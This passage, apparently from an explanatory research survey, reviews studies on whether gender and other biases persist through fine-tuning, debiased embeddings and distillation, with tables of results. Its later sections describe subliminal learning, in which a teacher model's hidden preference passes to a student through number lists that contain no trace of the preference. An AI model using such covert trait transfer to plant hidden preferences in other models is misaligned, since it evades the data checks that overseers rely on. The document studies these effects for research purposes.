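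Salman and colleagues had deliberately exaggerated the bias in these faces, but ordinary ImageNet models also pass on associations. Such a model associates yellow circles with tennis balls. After it was fine-tuned on a dataset with no tennis balls, drawing a yellow circle on the test images still pushed its predictions towards one class. The circle had no such effect on models trained from scratch on the same dataset.

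### When new data overwrite the bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one starting model to classify faces as men or women, which should make gender prominent in its activations, and three control models to recognise other attributes, such as hats. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs for each of 11 new attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the attribute whom the model labels as having it.

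Starting from the gender model produced more bias than starting from the most biased control for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags, but not for seven other attributes. The starting model mattered most when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data and harder to recognise than gender.

With more data, about 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for eyebags, the gender model ended up no more biased than the control. The starting model no longer made a difference, but both models still had whatever bias they had learned from the new data.

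Wang and Russakovsky therefore changed the fine-tuning data as well. In their test photographs, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. The table shows the results of raising this share in the data used to fine-tune MoCo, a general-purpose image model. Accuracy here is the probability that the model scores a random face with eyebags above a random face without them.

| Women among people with eyebags in the new data | Accuracy | False positive rate, women minus men |
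|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | −5 points |

A modest change in the data almost closed the gap. Reweighting existing photographs instead of collecting new ones reduced it less, from 45 to 17 points. With only 128 photographs, correcting the gap took larger changes to the data. The new data probably also contributed to the original gap, since four out of five people with eyebags in it were men. The table therefore shows that developers can correct the final model's bias, but it doesn't show how much of that bias the model inherited.

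### What explains the disagreement?

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the layers. This explains the yellow squares, where training every layer on corrected data removed the effect, but not the faces or the tennis balls, where bias survived even when every layer could change. Freezing layers also doesn't always prevent correction. Wang and Russakovsky note that Kirichenko and colleagues overcame misleading correlations by retraining only the last layer, using about 130,000 photographs.

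A more important difference is probably whether the new data contain examples that contradict the bias. Wang and Russakovsky's new data always included both women and men. Most of the biases that survived in Salman and colleagues' experiments involved something missing from the new data, such as men or tennis balls. If the new data contain no photographs of men, nothing in the training penalizes a network for associating men with old age.

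The exception is the balanced set of men and women. In that case, the starting model had already learned to judge age partly by gender, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's gender model had never learned the new tasks. Reliance on gender may be harder to overwrite when it already helps with the task. Salman and colleagues also asked whether any extra reliance on gender remained, while Wang and Russakovsky asked whether the gap became small, so a model that still relied slightly on gender could fail the first test and pass the second.

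### Correcting a language model before fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the other option, correcting the starting model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

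The researchers then used principal component analysis to find a bias subspace in RoBERTa's embeddings and subtracted it before fine-tuning. This reduced the model's tendency to associate occupations with "he" or "she". But after fine-tuning, the model recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female surgeons. Even when the researchers subtracted 50 times the usual amount, the gender gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the gaps in the uncorrected model.

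Steed and colleagues also replaced RoBERTa's weights with random numbers, so the starting model had no associations. Fine-tuning it on the biographies still produced nearly the same pattern of gaps (a correlation of 0.93), although accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%. The biographies alone were enough to create the bias, so the incomplete erasure described in earlier sections isn't the main reason it remains. Even a perfect correction of the starting model would probably have achieved little.

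Steed and colleagues got a different result on a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa wrongly flagged many harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". They removed every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms from the training data, but the pattern of errors hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93). The errors of a model trained from random weights on the same reduced data did not correlate significantly with the original pattern.

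Here RoBERTa already had the association before it was trained on the new data, and deleting the word from that data only removed the examples that might have corrected it. This resembles Salman and colleagues' experiment with photographs of women only.

Correcting a starting model may work better if it changes more than a few directions. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) trained a language model on one or more tasks with an added penalty for bias, then replaced its last layer and fine-tuned it on another task without the penalty. The paper reports that this can reduce bias in the new task, and Steed and colleagues accept that such training can help.

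These results come from image models and older language models, so they may not hold for current ones. Developers now often adapt a large language model by training a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones frozen. Salman and colleagues' results suggest that this could preserve more of the original bias, but the added weights can affect every layer, unlike retraining only the last layer.

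### Fair answers from a gendered representation

Correcting the fine-tuning data can make a model's answers fairer without making the model safe for others to build on. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on biographies that they had corrected in several ways. They then retrained only the last layer on the original biographies.

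They used compression, the description-length measure that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also used, to measure how easily a probe could read gender from the activations. One of their measures of bias was the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gap between women and men in how often the model recognised that they had that occupation. Another was the difference in false positive rates between women and men, summed over all occupations.

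| New training data | Compression of gender | Correlation, before → after retraining | False positive gap, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.08 → 0.07 |
| Balanced by leaving out biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.06 → 0.06 |

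Removing biographies from the training data until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men made the answers much fairer. But compression hardly changed, and retraining the last layer on the original data brought back most of the bias. The correction had mainly trained the last layer not to use the gender information, which a retrained layer could still use.

Removing names and gendered words instead made gender much harder to read, and little bias returned, but this correction had also reduced bias less to begin with. On the first measure, the model ended up no fairer than the one whose correction had failed (0.71 and 0.70). Low compression therefore suggests that a correction will last, but it doesn't show that the model is fair.

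Orgad and colleagues found a more durable correction for coreference resolution, the task of identifying which words refer to the same person. They added copies of the training sentences with the men changed to women. This cut the performance gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points, and retraining on the original data raised it only to 3.7. The correction also lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50.

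Balancing the biographies worked for Orgad and colleagues until they retrained the last layer, but it did little for Steed and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after balancing. One likely reason is that Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns. Balancing makes a pronoun like "she" useless for predicting the occupation. Without pronouns, the remaining gaps must come from subtler differences in how people write about women and men, which balancing doesn't remove.

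Orgad and colleagues retrained the last layer on the same task, so they didn't test whether bias would return in a new task. But a developer who reuses a model for a new task usually replaces its last layer, and would lose any correction the old layer contained.

### Systems built on corrected embeddings

A system that reuses only word embeddings inherits much less from the old model, but the embeddings can still affect its bias. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of language model, also changed the bias in the model's behaviour.

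*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* also describes coreference systems trained on corrected GloVe embeddings and tested on two sets of sentences. The first set contained "he" or "she", as in "The doctor hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed", where "she" refers to the doctor. The second used only "they" and an adjective that people associate with women, as in "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful".

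The table shows how many points better each system did on stereotypical sentences than on counter-stereotypical ones. A negative number means the system did better on the counter-stereotypical ones. The arrows show the effect of also correcting the new training data by adding copies of the sentences with the genders swapped.

| Embeddings | Sentences with "he" or "she" | Sentences with "they" |
|---|---|---|
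| Ordinary GloVe | 29.0 → 8.0 | 17.4 → 6.4 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' correction | 7.4 → 2.1 | 14.3 → 27.0 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe, last number dropped | 2.3 → −7.0 | 18.3 → 2.4 |
| RAN, which separates words that are close because of gender | 19.6 → −3.7 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| INLP | 10.0 → 7.1 | 22.4 → 8.3 |

Neutralising the gender direction removed most of the bias in sentences with "he" or "she" but little of it in sentences with "they". This fits Gonen and Goldberg's finding that neutralised words stay close to other words with the same gender stereotype.

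More thorough erasure didn't reliably help. INLP removed almost all the gender information that a linear classifier could find in the embeddings, yet the gap for "they" grew from 17.4 to 22.4 points. Swapping genders in the new data substantially reduced both gaps, even with uncorrected GloVe embeddings. Combining this swap with corrected embeddings gave erratic results, including the largest gap for "they" in the table. Each figure seems to come from a single trained system, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

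The systems also used a second set of embeddings, from a model called ELMo. The study didn't correct these, and they may have restored some of the bias. In an older system without ELMo, RAN reduced the gap for "he" and "she" from 30.2 points to 0.4, but in the newer system 19.6 points remained. ELMo can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' correction worked better in the newer system, leaving 7.4 points instead of 15.7.

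### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also inherit a trait from another model without sharing its weights or embeddings. Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher writes stories in which every nurse is a woman, the student can learn the stereotype from them, and a developer can check the stories for it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a less obvious way for a student to acquire a teacher's trait, which they called subliminal learning.

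Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, followed the same basic procedure. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, for example with an instruction, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept 30,000 answers containing only numbers below 1,000 and used them to train a student model, a fresh copy of the original. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often, although its training data never mentioned animals. Correcting such data by removing every mention of a trait therefore may not stop the trait from passing on.

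Hadley and Gultepe gave some of their teachers the preference by steering instead, which lets us check whether the student learns the same direction. They measured how training had changed the student's activations. The average change closely matched the teacher's steering vector, especially at the layer where they had steered the teacher. A direction can therefore pass from one model to another through lists of numbers. Students of teachers given an instruction showed no such match, even though they had learned the preference at least as well.

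### The argument for shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student start with the same weights. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the teacher's preference came from a small change δ to those weights, and J is the matrix that says how the number outputs respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's number outputs then shift by about Jδ. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first training step is

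Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ · δ = η ‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. Learning to copy the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it.

For example, take a model with two weights, a and b, whose number output is a + b and whose preference for owls is b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raised b by 1, which also raised its number output by 1. Training a student from the same starting point to copy the new number output will raise both weights by 0.5, since both affect that output equally, so its preference for owls will also rise by 0.5. In a model from a different starting point, the number output might still be a + b while the preference for owls is b − a. Copying the same numbers would again raise both weights by 0.5, but the preference for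 owls wouldn't change.

Hadley and Gultepe make the stronger claim that a preference can transfer only if the teacher and student share initial weights. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. They take this to mean that the preference reaches the numbers through accidental connections in the weights, which only a very similar model would share. The experiment supports that explanation, but the teacher and student were always identical, so it did not test whether a preference can transfer between different models.

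### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and how much these students' probability of naming it rose.

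| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
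| Different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, far more students exceeded the controls than chance would produce. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared initial weights, but it was usually weak between different models. The median rises include only students that exceeded every control, so the typical effect across all students was smaller than those medians. There were exceptions, including a Pythia student that gained 61 points even though its initial weights and data order both differed from its teacher's.

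The two papers also use "initialisation" for different things. In Cloud and colleagues' argument, teacher and student have the same weights just before the teacher acquires its preference. Tang and colleagues mean the random weights before pretraining, and two models that start from the same random weights but are trained on their texts in a different order end up with different weights. So only the "same model" rows meet the argument's condition, and they show by far the strongest transfer, as the argument predicts. In OLMo, transfer was no stronger between models that shared their initial random weights than between models that shared their training text.

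The results may also conflict because the preference doesn't always affect the numbers in the same way. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that related changes largely removed the effect in chat models. A different model might pick up a change in number frequencies more easily than a pattern that depends on one network's weights, but Tang and colleagues ran this test only on identical models.

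Developers also often train a student on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that this transferred preferences more consistently and with less training. The texts contained no animal names, but the teacher still assigned probabilities to those names, and leaving those probabilities out of training sharply reduced the transfer. If gender preferences transfer the same way, a student could learn a teacher's preference for "he" from texts that contain no pronouns.

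### Would it work for gender?

The experiments described here used preferences for animals, colours, trees and cities, not demographic traits such as gender or age. A favourite animal is easy to test because the model can name it in one word. A gender stereotype affects many different answers, and the student may already have the same stereotype from pretraining, which would make any transfer harder to detect.

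*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gives some reason to think that a broader association could pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs. Zhao and Zhong measured how this training changed the student's probability of naming each of 30 related answers. In 75% of tests, another answer, often a similar one, gained more than the teacher's preference. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could increase its student's liking for green more than for emerald. Every student started from the same model as its teacher, so this doesn't show that related traits pass between different models.

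To test this for gender, researchers could make two copies of a model, strengthening the gender stereotypes in one and neutralising the gender direction in the other. Each copy would then act as a teacher, writing lists of numbers to train fresh copies of the original model. Lists from the unmodified model would serve as a control. Researchers could measure how often each student writes "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses, and whether its activations have moved along its teacher's gender direction. Repeating the test with a student from another model family would show whether neutralising the teacher also affects students that are not copies of the original model.
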